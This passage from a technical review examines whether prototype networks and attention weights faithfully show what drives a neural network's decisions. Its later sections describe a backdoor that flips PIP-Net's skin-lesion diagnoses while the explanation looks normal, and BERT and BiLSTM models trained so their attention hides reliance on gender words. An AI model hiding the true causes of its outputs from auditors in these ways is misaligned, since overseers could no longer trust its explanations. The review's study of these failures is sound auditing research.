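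*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of this family of networks, lists three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the linear layer and the dependence on prototype scores. The prototypes are meaningful to a viewer only if the box marks the part of the photograph that produced the match, and if patches with similar vectors look alike to a person for the same reason that their vectors are similar.

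### Whether the box is in the right place

Enlarging the grid assumes that the vector in the bottom-right cell describes the bottom-right of the photograph. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) disproves this with a small example. A 3 × 3 image, black except for its top-left pixel, passes through two convolutional layers whose filters copy the value found diagonally up and to the left. The first layer moves the bright value to the centre. The second layer keeps only every other position and puts the value in the bottom-right cell of a 2 × 2 grid. Enlarging that grid marks the bottom-right of the image as relevant, although only the top-left pixel had any influence.

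The same error can occur with real encoders, even though nobody would train such a network on purpose. The receptive field of a vector is the region of the image that can influence it. In ResNet-50, a common encoder, this region measures 427 × 427 pixels, which is larger than the whole photograph. The vector assigned to a bird's head can therefore also depend on the bird's tail or the branch it sits on.

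In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prototype's score depends on pixels outside its box. For each test photograph of a bird, they found the highest-scoring prototype and drew its box, using the top 10% of pixels instead of the top 5%. They then altered only pixels outside the box, searching for the changes that would lower the score most. If the box contained every pixel that affected the score, these changes could not lower it. They ran the test on ProtoPNet and three related networks, then repeated it after a change to the training meant to reduce this dependence.

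| Network | Match score lost | Shift of the box | Accuracy before and after altering pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| TesNet, repaired | 0.1% | 9.0% | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 8.4% | 30.0% | 81.2%, 77.4% |
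| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 1.7% | 20.7% | 82.9%, 78.0% |

The shift is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that they do not share. Changes that a viewer of the box would have considered irrelevant cut ProtoPNet's best match score by almost a quarter. On average, more than 13 prototypes of other species overtook the one under attack. These are worst cases, because an optimizer chose the changes, and ordinary variation in the background might matter much less. With VGG16, an encoder with a narrower receptive field, the score fell by only 7.0%, which is consistent with wide receptive fields causing the problem.

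The repair changes the training so that the network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and is penalized for differences between the two score maps. The second pass lengthened training by about 40%. Sacha and colleagues also covered random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. For ProtoPNet, this random covering alone reduced the lost score to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. The repaired ProtoPNet depends much less on what lies outside the box, so the box is more accurate even though it is drawn the same way. ProtoPool hardly improved.

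One can also leave the network unchanged and draw a better map. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) proposes prototypical relevance propagation, which assigns a prototype's whole score to the grid cell that matched it best. It divides the score among that cell's numbers, giving most to those closest to the prototype's. Then it works back through the encoder layer by layer to the pixels, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it according to how much they contributed.

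The test used photographs of horses, some of which carried a photographer's watermark. ProtoPNet's own map for one horse prototype highlighted a corner containing both grass and the watermark, so a viewer could not tell which had mattered. The new map highlighted mainly the watermark text.

An experiment with traffic signs shows how a coarse map can hide what prototypes have learned. Gautam and colleagues pasted a yellow square onto every stop sign in the training data. The trained network recognized 100% of stop signs with the square and 6.5% of those without it. If one prototype had learned the square, a user could find that prototype in the display and delete it. None of the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, but two seemed to include part of it, and deleting both cut accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%. After the researchers retrained the final layer, however,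 accuracy on those signs returned to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The remaining eight prototypes evidently carried information about the square too. In a second network, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, relevance propagation showed that all ten prototypes responded to it to some degree.

Wolf and colleagues trace matches back to pixels with Shapley values, a method from game theory. A pixel's share is the weighted average of how much the distance to the prototype changes when that pixel is added to each possible set of the other pixels. Pixels without influence get zero, and the shares add up to the difference in distance between the full image and a blank one. ProtoPNet's enlarged maps have neither property. An exact calculation would require far too many runs of the network, so they approximate it. They also drop the logarithm from the similarity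 score.

One test compared the two kinds of map by removing pixels, in order of their supposed importance, from the training image behind each prototype, where the distance is exactly zero. Removing the pixels that the Shapley maps ranked highest changed the distance over 1,000 times as much as removing those that ProtoPNet's maps ranked highest. Part of this gap may arise because deleting scattered pixels creates noise all over an image, while deleting a compact region leaves the rest intact.

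The Shapley maps are also hard to read. They indicate that most prototypes depend on much of the image, including large parts of the background, so a prototype can no longer be shown as a neat crop. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They call an explanation faithful if it satisfies a list of mathematical conditions, but a map can satisfy all of them without giving a viewer a usable reason.

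Another option is an encoder whose design guarantees that a small box is accurate. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) describes Proto-BagNet, a network built to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans of 496 × 496 pixels. Each vector in its grid has a receptive field of only 33 × 33 pixels. The display draws exactly that square, and no pixel outside it can change the score inside it, though a change elsewhere can still create a better match at another location. Even here, the usual box around the top 5% of values would have been misleading, because it covered almost the whole retina.

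The network has ten prototypes and averages the five best-matching patches for each. To check that nothing else mattered, Djoumessi and colleagues masked everything in each test image except these patches, which together cover at most 22% of it. The network separated diseased from healthy eyes just as well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.992 in both cases (1 would be perfect separation). Masking the patches that matched disease prototypes then lowered the predicted probability of drusen in diseased eyes by 0.42 on average.

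Accuracy on the test set was 96.8%, against 99.8% for a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 encoder. The paper describes the two as comparable, but on 498 images that means about 16 errors instead of one, and nearly all the additional errors were missed cases of disease. The design suits drusen unusually well because they fit into a 33-pixel square, but it would not suit a feature that shows only in the arrangement of distant parts.

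### Whether a match means resemblance

Even a correct box around a bird's foot does not show which feature of the foot matched. It could be the webbing, the red colour or the scaly texture. That feature determines which other birds the network will match to the same prototype.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, set out to supply the missing reason. They made five altered copies of each photograph, with weaker contrast, weaker saturation, shifted hue, warped shapes or smoothed texture. They tuned the strength of the alterations so that each kind moved the encoder's vectors by the same average distance. The importance of hue for a match is then

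importance = score of the original patch − score of the patch with shifted hue

and likewise for the other four. For a general description of a prototype, they averaged these differences over all training images, giving more weight to images that matched the prototype well.

Some prototypes matched images on surprising features. For one that showed webbed feet, hue mattered far more than shape, and the best-matching test images from other species showed red feet. A person would probably take this prototype for a detector of swimming birds. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but its closest matches shared dark and light stripes around the eye and included birds with black eyes. A green patch from a spotted catbird matched a patch of a different colour because both were speckled.

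This kind of analysis gives a reason for the match as well as its location, which a map of pixels cannot do. However, smoothing the texture also changes shapes a little, so the five measurements overlap, and a reason outside those five will be missed or mistaken for one of them. The true reasons are unknown, so the explanations can't be checked against them. Nauta and colleagues compared importance scores from training and test images to see whether they were stable, but the tiny p-values they report would normally indicate a difference, not agreement. The best evidence is the check against other species, because it tests a prediction. If the prototype responds to red, red feet of any shape should match it, and they did.

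In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to people only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They challenged both directions of this assumption. To show that the network can match patches that look different to a person, they took a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then searched for noise that would make the same prototype match an absurd place, such as the stomach. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice.

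On 200 correctly classified photographs, the attack succeeded for 99.5% with one encoder and 93.0% with another. The attack succeeded if at least one of the five best-matching prototypes scored higher in the new place than in its old one. In the paper's examples, the network still named the right species, so a user who checked only the label would have seen nothing wrong.

Small, carefully chosen noise can mislead almost any neural network, and Hoffmann and colleagues do not find this result very surprising. The explanation was still accurate, but only in the narrow sense that the network did match the stomach with the head prototype. The pictures are meant to show why the network made that match, but a viewer who sees a head beside a stomach learns only that two vectors were close.

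Training on noisy images, the standard defence, reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also cut accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first encoder and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second.

Their other experiment involves no attacker. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all photographs of these species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people hardly notice. Something similar could easily happen if one hospital supplies all the pictures of a disease and compresses its files more than others do. Networks trained on this mixture correctly classified 80% to 82% of test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% of the original, uncompressed test set. Photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both test sets, so the whole loss came from the species with compressed training images. Accuracy on those species must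 have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

The display did not reveal this. For a compressed photograph, it sensibly paired part of the bird with a similar part of another bird of the same species. Without the compression, the scores of those pairs fell sharply and other prototypes moved to the top. The scores had depended heavily on traces of compression, which a picture of a wing cannot show. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training images at random, regardless of species, accuracy was 75% to 78% on both test sets and the scores became much steadier, though not completely so. That remedy requires somebody to suspect compression beforehand.

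Neither experiment shows that most matches are wrong. Chen and colleagues found in their own analysis that the patches closest to a prototype generally showed the same part of a bird, and Hoffmann and colleagues agree that ProtoPNets usually make decisions people can understand. But agreement on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that the network matches patches by the same features people use. If all the red feet in the training data are webbed, a detector of red and a detector of webbing will choose the same patches.

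### Birds that match cars

The tests so far concern networks from 2018 to 2024, most of them with convolutional encoders. Later designs use vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches linked by attention. Baniecki and Biecek (*Birds look like cars*, 2025) examined one such design, ProtoViT, and found that a mismatch between vectors and pictures remained.

They trained ProtoViT to recognize the 200 bird species. Then they replaced every prototype with the closest vector they could find among patches of car photographs, and fine-tuned the network. In a milder version, they used photographs of bird species outside the original 200. The table gives the accuracy with three encoders.

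| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the best encoder, swapping birds for cars lowered performance by only 1.5 points. The resulting explanations look absurd. The network recognizes a least auklet, a small seabird, chiefly because its eye matches a car's headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Black wings match black car doors, and blue feathers match blue paint.

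These car prototypes pass the formal test that was supposed to make ProtoPNet's explanations faithful, since each is the exact encoding of a patch of a real photograph. But an encoder maps many different pictures to nearly the same vector, and projection only ensures that the displayed picture is one of them, not that it represents the others. Whether the prototype shows a bird, which looks right, or a car depends on which set of photographs it is projected onto.

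The high accuracy also has a fairly simple explanation. An input's similarities to 2,000 varied reference vectors contain a lot of information about where its own vector lies, much as distances to enough landmarks fix a position on a map. A linear layer can learn to use these similarities whatever the prototypes depict, so good accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes mean what they appear to show.

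Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The experiment does not quite establish this. An attacker with full control of the network chose the cars deliberately, whereas an honest designer would have used birds, which lie closer to the learned vectors and may well share more with them. With the smallest encoder, using cars lowered accuracy by almost seven points. But the experiment does show how easily people find reasons for a match. Anyone who sees the black wing and the black car door can explain the match by colour, and nothing in the display shows whether that explanation is any better founded than the one about two similar wings. User studies would be needed to show how far such explanations mislead people in practice.

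They also showed that an attacker can keep the cause of a decision out of the displayed explanation. They attacked PIP-Net, a prototype network that skips projection and illustrates each prototype with the patches that activate it most. The network classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. They continued its training on copies of the images with a small mark in one corner and the opposite label, while keeping the encoder's vectors for the marked copies close to those for the originals so that the explanation would barely change.

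With the most vulnerable encoder, accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%, while adding the mark flipped the prediction in 91.0% of cases. In successful examples, the highlighted patches lay on the lesion, not the mark. When Baniecki and Biecek no longer required the explanations to stay the same, the success rate rose to 97.3%, and the display showed new, convincing evidence for the wrong diagnosis. The attack sometimes failed, and for certain marks or corners the display highlighted the mark itself.

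PIP-Net's final layer is as simple as ProtoPNet's, and its prototype scores still added up to the prediction in all of these cases. The manipulation took place in the encoder, before any comparison with a prototype. An auditor who inspected every prototype in advance would also have missed it, because none of the pictures illustrating the prototypes contained the mark.

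## Why a large retrieval weight need not mean a large effect on the output

A stored photograph's retrieval weight gives only its share of the readout. The photograph's effect on the output also depends on its value, which the weight multiplies, and on what the later layers do with the result. This is true even if the photograph is easy to recognise and the network matched it for a reason a person would accept.

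### Weight times value

In the cat-and-dog network the values were labels, so one unit of weight counted the same whichever photograph it fell on. Many memories return learned vectors instead, and these can differ a great deal. Keep the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and let a linear output layer turn the readout into a score for "cat" by multiplying it with a fixed vector *u*:

score = u · Σ wᵢvᵢ = Σ wᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ = u · vᵢ

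Here cᵢ is what pattern *i* would add to the score if it had all the weight, and wᵢcᵢ is its contribution. Suppose the three patterns have c = 0.1, 0.2 and 10.

| Pattern | Weight | c | Contribution | Change in score if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.07 | +1.82 |
| Second | 0.245 | 0.2 | 0.05 | +0.26 |
| Third | 0.090 | 10 | 0.90 | −0.89 |

The pattern with 9% of the weight supplies 89% of the score of 1.02, but it would appear last in a display ranked by weight.

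As in the original bank, softmax redistributes a deleted pattern's weight. Part of the first pattern's weight passes to the third, so deleting the first nearly triples the score even though its contribution was positive. In general, deleting pattern *i* changes a score *y* by

wᵢ (y − cᵢ) / (1 − wᵢ)

So deleting a pattern changes the score only to the extent that its value *c* differs from the blend *y*. Deleting a pattern with 90% of the weight would not change the score if its *c* equaled *y*.

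Large contributions can also cancel. With the same weights and c = 3, −8 and 5, the contributions are 2.00, −1.96 and 0.45, and the score is 0.49. If the network answers "cat" whenever the score is above zero, blanking the first pattern's value lowers the score to −1.51 and flips the answer. Blanking the first two together leaves a score of 0.45, so the answer is still "cat". In the original bank, by contrast, blanking either of the two cats alone didn't change the answer, but blanking both did. Someone who sees only the first pattern and its two thirds of the weight can't tell that the second pattern almost entirely offsets its contribution.

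All of this assumes a linear layer after the memory. If the later layers are nonlinear, the output may not divide into shares. For example, a unit that passes on only the part of its input above 1 outputs 0.1 when it receives contributions of 0.7 and 0.4. Removing either contribution reduces the output to zero, so each accounts for all of it. An entire read can also matter little, however sharp its weights. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each performing its own read. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes work from 2019 in which researchers removed heads and found that those putting high weights on the neighbouring word were among the least important.

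### How long the value vectors are in practice

The hundredfold difference in the example is invented, but trained networks do use the size of their values to offset the weights. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) examined BERT, an early text transformer with 144 attention heads. They wrote each head's output as a sum of weight times transformed vector, as above, and measured the lengths of the transformed vectors on 992 Wikipedia passages. On average across the heads, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

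The largest discrepancy concerned a marker that BERT's input format places between passages. Earlier researchers had noticed that this marker receives very large weights, but that changing them hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. They take this to support an earlier guess that the marker receives the weight when a head has nothing useful to retrieve. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere, and placing it on a very short vector adds little to the output.

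The same thing could happen in a memory of training images. One stored pattern might receive most of the weight whenever no retrieval was needed. It would then appear at the top of the display for many inputs while adding almost nothing to the output.

For ordinary words, the correlation between weight and vector length was only −0.06, so shorter vectors did not systematically offset larger weights. But common words did count for less in BERT because their vectors tended to be shorter (the rank correlation between rarity and length was 0.75), while the weights showed almost no relation to frequency.

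Length is a better guide than weight alone, but it leaves out direction. A long vector at right angles to *u* contributes nothing to the score, and two long vectors in opposite directions cancel. If all the values in a memory have the same length, multiplying the weights by length doesn't change their ranking, although the contributions could still differ widely. If a single linear layer follows the memory, wᵢcᵢ is as easy to compute as the weight, so there is no need to rely on length.

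### Changing the weights after training

Researchers who study language have argued about this since 2019 as the question of whether attention is explanation. The networks in dispute are mostly text classifiers whose memory bank is the text, with one vector for each word, and an output layer classifies the readout. Before then, people had been highlighting the heavily weighted words in a text and offering them as the reason for its classification.

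Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether retrieval weights explain a network's decisions. They worked mainly with networks whose encoder, a BiLSTM, reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can depend on all the others. They first compared the ranking of words by weight with two other rankings. One used the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while the weights stay fixed. The other used the change in output when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ was 0.37 for the gradient ranking and about 0.3 for the deletion ranking. On messages about baseball or hockey, no value exceeded 0.14.

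With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with the gradients rose to about 0.65 on both sets of texts, and agreement with deletion rose by roughly 0.375 on average across all the tasks. This suggests that much of the weak agreement comes from the BiLSTM. A heavily weighted vector is at one word's position, but its content may come from elsewhere in the sentence.

Jain and Wallace then altered the weights of trained networks but nothing else. In one test, they shuffled the weights at random 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. For one damning film review, the network put a large weight on the word "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Shuffling also made little difference for many other texts in which one word had a large weight.

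In the other test, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than one percentage point (five for question answering). For the same review, they found a set that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and left the output at 0.01. They measured the difference between sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69, and the search often came close to that maximum.

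The formula for contributions helps explain these results. Changing the weights from wᵢ to wᵢ′ changes a linear score by Σ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ)cᵢ, which is zero if every cᵢ is the same. A BiLSTM can spread the gist of a review over all its word vectors, so it hardly matters which of them receive the most weight. The same is true of a bank of stored photographs when the top hundred patterns all have the value "cat".

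One exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where changing the weights for patients with the disease changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are almost enough to make the diagnosis, in which case only a few vectors carry the evidence and the network has to rely on them.

### Weights the network would not have produced

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the altered weights. A network computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with all its other parts, so overwriting the weights by hand, separately for every text, does not show that any trained network would produce them. The search also had a lot of freedom, because it had to keep only one output number steady while adjusting one weight per word, and the average film review in the data has 179 words.

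To test whether the networks needed attention at all, they first trained versions with equal weights on every word and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when there are no misses and no false alarms. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on baseball and hockey. Shuffling the weights in these tasks proves little, because accuracy barely depended on them. On diabetes, F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

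They then trained whole networks to imitate an original network's predictions while moving their retrieval weights away from the original's. This search was much more constrained, because one set of parameters had to work for every text, but it still succeeded. On film reviews, a network with an average divergence of 0.405 matched the original's F1, and its predicted probabilities differed by 0.014 on average. On short film comments, the divergence reached 0.514 and the probabilities differed by 0.036 on average. These weights are less extreme than those from the search on single texts, but a real network produces them. Two networks can therefore make nearly the same predictions and give a reader quite different lists of important words.

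Ordinary training can have this effect without anyone intending it. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks from different random starting values, the weights for patients without diabetes varied widely between networks, but the weights for short comments on films were surprisingly stable.

Last, they tested whether the weights carry information about the words themselves. They took a simple network that sees each word in isolation, forced it to use weights from elsewhere, and trained it on the task.

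| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself. The weights from the network trained to differ were worse than equal weights on both sets of film texts. They worked well on anaemia, but there they had also stayed closer to the original weights. The original weights therefore do identify words that are informative for the task, but this does not establish how much each word changed the original network's output.

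Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached a similarly favourable result. They measured the mutual information between the network's output and the vectors at each weight rank, which is high when knowing the vector makes the output easier to predict. In a BiLSTM with additive attention, a common way of scoring matches, the more heavily weighted vectors tended to be more informative, but this ordering broke down when the weights were nearly equal. Even in a network whose weights tend to track informativeness, then, a list of the five most heavily weighted patterns means little when the softmax is nearly flat. Like probing, measuring mutual information cannot replace an intervention.

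### Training a network to hide what it uses

The most damaging result for anyone who audits a network by its weights comes from Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They chose tasks in which certain words were essential for high accuracy, and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total weight on the chosen words)

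The penalty grows without limit as the chosen words' share of the weight approaches 100%. λ sets the penalty's importance relative to accuracy. The table gives results for λ = 0.1, along with the accuracy of networks trained without the chosen words.

| Network and task | Weight on the chosen words, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, surgeon or other physician | 50.3%, 0.08% | 96.4%, 96.4% | 93.3% |
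| BiLSTM, gender of a biography's subject | 96.8%, under 0.001% | 100%, 100% | 63.3% |
| Separate word vectors, same gender task | 99.2%, 3.4% | 100%, 99.4% | 66.8% |
| BERT, film comment with an irrelevant sentence added | 96.2%, under 0.01% | 90.8%, 90.7% | 50.4% |

In the first three rows, the chosen words were those that reveal gender, such as "she" and "Mr". In the last row, they were the whole film comment, and the BERT figures are for the head that gave the comment the most weight. BERT classified the comment almost as well as before, even though its weights made it look as if it had used only the irrelevant sentence. The trick did not always work, and on that last task the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%.

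Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the networks got around the penalty. The BiLSTM moved the information to neighbouring words before the weighting, and it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly with the weights of the gendered words set to zero. The network with separate word vectors could not do this, so it made the vectors of the gendered words much longer, and a small weight times a long vector carried the signal. Setting those small weights to zero cut its accuracy to about 50%. This is the invented example with *c* = 10, except that the network learned it in training.

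They also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. With the original weights, the students answered yes for 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, they never answered yes, although that network also relied on gender. The students rated how well the highlighted words captured the network's reasons at 2.67 out of 4 for the manipulated weights and 3.00 for the original ones. Three readers is a very small sample, but the drop from 66% to zero is large enough to be clear without detailed statistics.

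The experiment shows that low weights cannot prove that a network ignored something. It does not show that ordinary weights mislead, because nobody trains a memory this way by accident. In a memory of training images, the first way around the penalty is unavailable if the encoder processes each image separately, because a stored vector then contains no information about its neighbours in the bank. The second still works wherever training can adjust the size of the values.

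### Testing the weights of a particular network

*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) describes the general dispute as ongoing, but reports a consensus that attention supplies at least one explanation, if not the only one. It also describes attention rollout, which traces influence through many layers by multiplying their matrices of attention weights. That product does not include the values, so rollout ignores them at every layer.

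Other researchers now test the weights of the particular network they want to explain. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, removes the most heavily weighted sentences and checks whether the predictions change. *CVTA* (2026) runs a similar test on a network that forecasts irregularly timed measurements. On medical data, the paper set the weights of the three most heavily weighted variables to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and compared the error on the same targets. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420). Masking the least weighted variables had almost no effect.

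This is good evidence that, on average over a test set, that network's weights separate variables that matter from variables that don't. It is weaker evidence about any single forecast, or about which of the top three variables mattered most. The average rise in error can also understate how much individual forecasts shift, because some shifts bring a forecast closer to the truth.

### Signals that the experimenter planted

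All the tests so far compare the weights with some other measure of importance, which may itself be wrong. When experimenters build the data themselves, they know where the evidence is.

Pruthi and colleagues did this with strings of up to 32 symbols that a network had to output in reverse order, so that exactly one input symbol determines each output symbol. Ordinarily trained networks put 94.1% of their weight on the determining symbol when reversing strings and 98.8% when copying them. With the penalty, a network reversed strings with 99.8% accuracy while giving that symbol only 0.01% of the weight. A network without attention reached 84.1% accuracy. So ordinary training can put nearly all the weight on the input that determines the output, but high accuracy does not guarantee that it has done so.

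Detecting past infections from a patient's immune receptors is a harder case. Immune cells use these receptors to recognise viruses and other threats, and a person's full collection of them is called the immune repertoire. A blood sample yields several hundred thousand receptor sequences, each a string of about 14 amino acids, and past infection with a given virus may affect only a handful. *Modern Hopfield Networks and Attention for Immune Repertoire Classification* (Widrich, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) presents DeepRC, a network built to detect such infections. Its memory bank holds the patient's own sequences, so it retrieves evidence from the current case rather than from past patients.

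DeepRC computes a value and a key for each sequence, using a separate part of the network for each. It learns a single query during training and uses it for every patient. DeepRC keeps the 10% of sequences with the highest retrieval weights, and one output layer classifies the weighted sum of their values. Each training label applies to a whole patient, so no labels mark which sequences matter.

To test DeepRC, Widrich and colleagues planted short motifs in the sequences of half the patients and measured the area under the curve, where guessing scores 0.5. When one noisy motif occurred in 0.1% of 10,000 real sequences, or about ten per patient, DeepRC scored 0.98 and the next best method scored 0.64. With artificial sequences, DeepRC scored 0.998 when about 140 of 285,000 carried the motif. It failed on most datasets in which the motif occurred in 0.01% of about 316,000 sequences. The detailed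 results at that frequency range from 0.49 to 0.70, although according to the paper's summary every method scored below 0.55.

High scores like these mean that the planted sequences affected the output. They can't be used to tell how much of the effect came from the weights and how much from the values, because DeepRC computes the two separately. Widrich and colleagues write that the weights "directly indicate the importance of a sequence". But to recover the planted motifs from the trained network, they used Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates contributions to the output by adding up gradients between a blank input and the real one. The recovered motifs matched the planted ones well, which is evidence that the estimated contributions are accurate.

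The direct evidence about DeepRC's attention weights comes from real patients, some of whom carried cytomegalovirus, a common virus. Earlier researchers had linked 164 sequences to the virus, using largely the same collection of patients. DeepRC gave these sequences higher weights than the rest (p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁹³), and about 150 of them fell in the top tenth of all sequences. But the median sequence on the list was at about the 98th percentile, so in a repertoire of 300,000, roughly 5,000 sequences would have higher weights. A biologist could use the weights to narrow a search, but the ten most heavily weighted sequences might include none of the known ones. Some of those 5,000 may be real discoveries, but confirming them would require laboratory work.

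### When the weight settles on the planted item

Levien and GrandPre (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data*, worked out when a network of this general kind can learn to put its weight on a planted item. In their model, each set contains *n* items, each a vector of *d* random numbers. In some sets, one item is the planted target pattern. The label is the highest true score in the set. The network scores each item by its match with a learned direction, turns the scores into softmax weights with a learned sharpness λ, and outputs a weighted sum of the same scores, up to a scale factor.

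Let *u* be the overlap between the learned direction and the true one, with 1 for a perfect match, and let *r* be the strength of the target. Define α = (log n)/d. As *n* and *d* grow together with α fixed, the weight of the planted item goes to 1 if r·u is above a threshold φ, and to 0 if it is below. The threshold is

φ = α/λ + λ/2 if λ < √(2α), and φ = √(2α) otherwise

Like the threshold Park derived, it compares the planted item's score with the logarithm of its rivals' total. The simulations used α = 0.05 and *r* = 1.2, for instance with 1,808 items of 150 numbers each.

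| Sharpness λ | Overlap needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.854 |
| 0.2 | 0.292 |
| 0.316 or more | 0.264 |

Below the threshold, the output does not depend on the learned direction *u*, so gradient descent leaves *u* where it started. In finite-size simulations, networks that started above and below the threshold behaved visibly differently, much as the theory predicts. Whether the weights end up on the cause can therefore depend on where training began.

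The result also depends on the kind of label. With yes-or-no labels and the usual training objective for classifiers, if a network starts above the threshold but with λ below √(2α), training gradually lowers λ until the planted item loses its weight again. With λ above √(2α), the sharpness stays fixed and the overlap rises towards 1. These results hold exactly only in the limit of infinite size and for random, unrelated rivals.

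In this model, a heavily weighted item cannot have a negligible value, because the same number is both its match score and its value. DeepRC and most transformers compute the two separately, so the theory shows when their retrieval weight concentrates on an item, but not whether that item has a large effect on the output.

### When weights do point to the cause

With a linear output layer, the weights rank the patterns by contribution whenever every cᵢ has the same size. This is true when labels are used as values, and in any design whose output is a plain weighted vote. With learned values, the cᵢ can differ in size, but a large enough weight can make up for some of the difference. A pattern with weight *w* contributes more than all the others together if each of their *c* values is less than w/(1 − w) times as large as its own. That factor is about 2 for a weight of 0.665 and 19 for a weight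 of 0.95. If a memory's *c* values varied as much as the vector lengths in BERT's most variable head, the top pattern would need a weight of about 0.93 to guarantee that it contributed more than the rest.

A large weight also has little effect if the stored values are nearly the same, as they may have been in many of the film reviews. The weights still describe the readout correctly, but almost any others would have produced the same output. It's then more accurate to tell a user that the network retrieved hundreds of patterns favouring "cat" than to show the one that happened to rank first.

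For a large retrieval weight to indicate a large effect on the output, each stored vector has to represent its own item and not its neighbours, and the training objective must not reward the network for how it distributes its retrieval weights. Neither condition can be checked from the weights alone. A designer can check the first by looking at the encoder, as the contrast between the BiLSTM and the simpler encoder suggests. An outside auditor usually cannot check the second without the training code, and would do better to delete the stored patterns in question and see whether the answer changes.

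## Networks in which every decision passes through the memory

The claim that retrieved patterns explain a decision is strongest when the network's output consists only of retrieved content, with no path around the memory. If the stored values are also labels, a pattern's weight is its contribution to the decision, as in the cat-and-dog vote. Several working classifiers have this form, and most lose little accuracy as a result.

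### Votes by nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, make a voting classifier out of an ordinary trained network. They run every training image through the network and store the vector that each layer produces. For a new image, they find the 75 training images with the closest vectors at each layer and collect their labels. For each possible label *j*, they then count the dissenters:

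α(x, j) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

With four layers there are 300 neighbours. If 240 of them are stop signs, the other 60 count against the label "stop sign". The label's score is the share of images in a separate labelled set of 750 or 850 that had at least as many neighbours counting against their true label. The method picks the label with the highest score. A larger count against a label can never raise its score, so the method picks the label with the most neighbours, unless two labels tie for the highest score.

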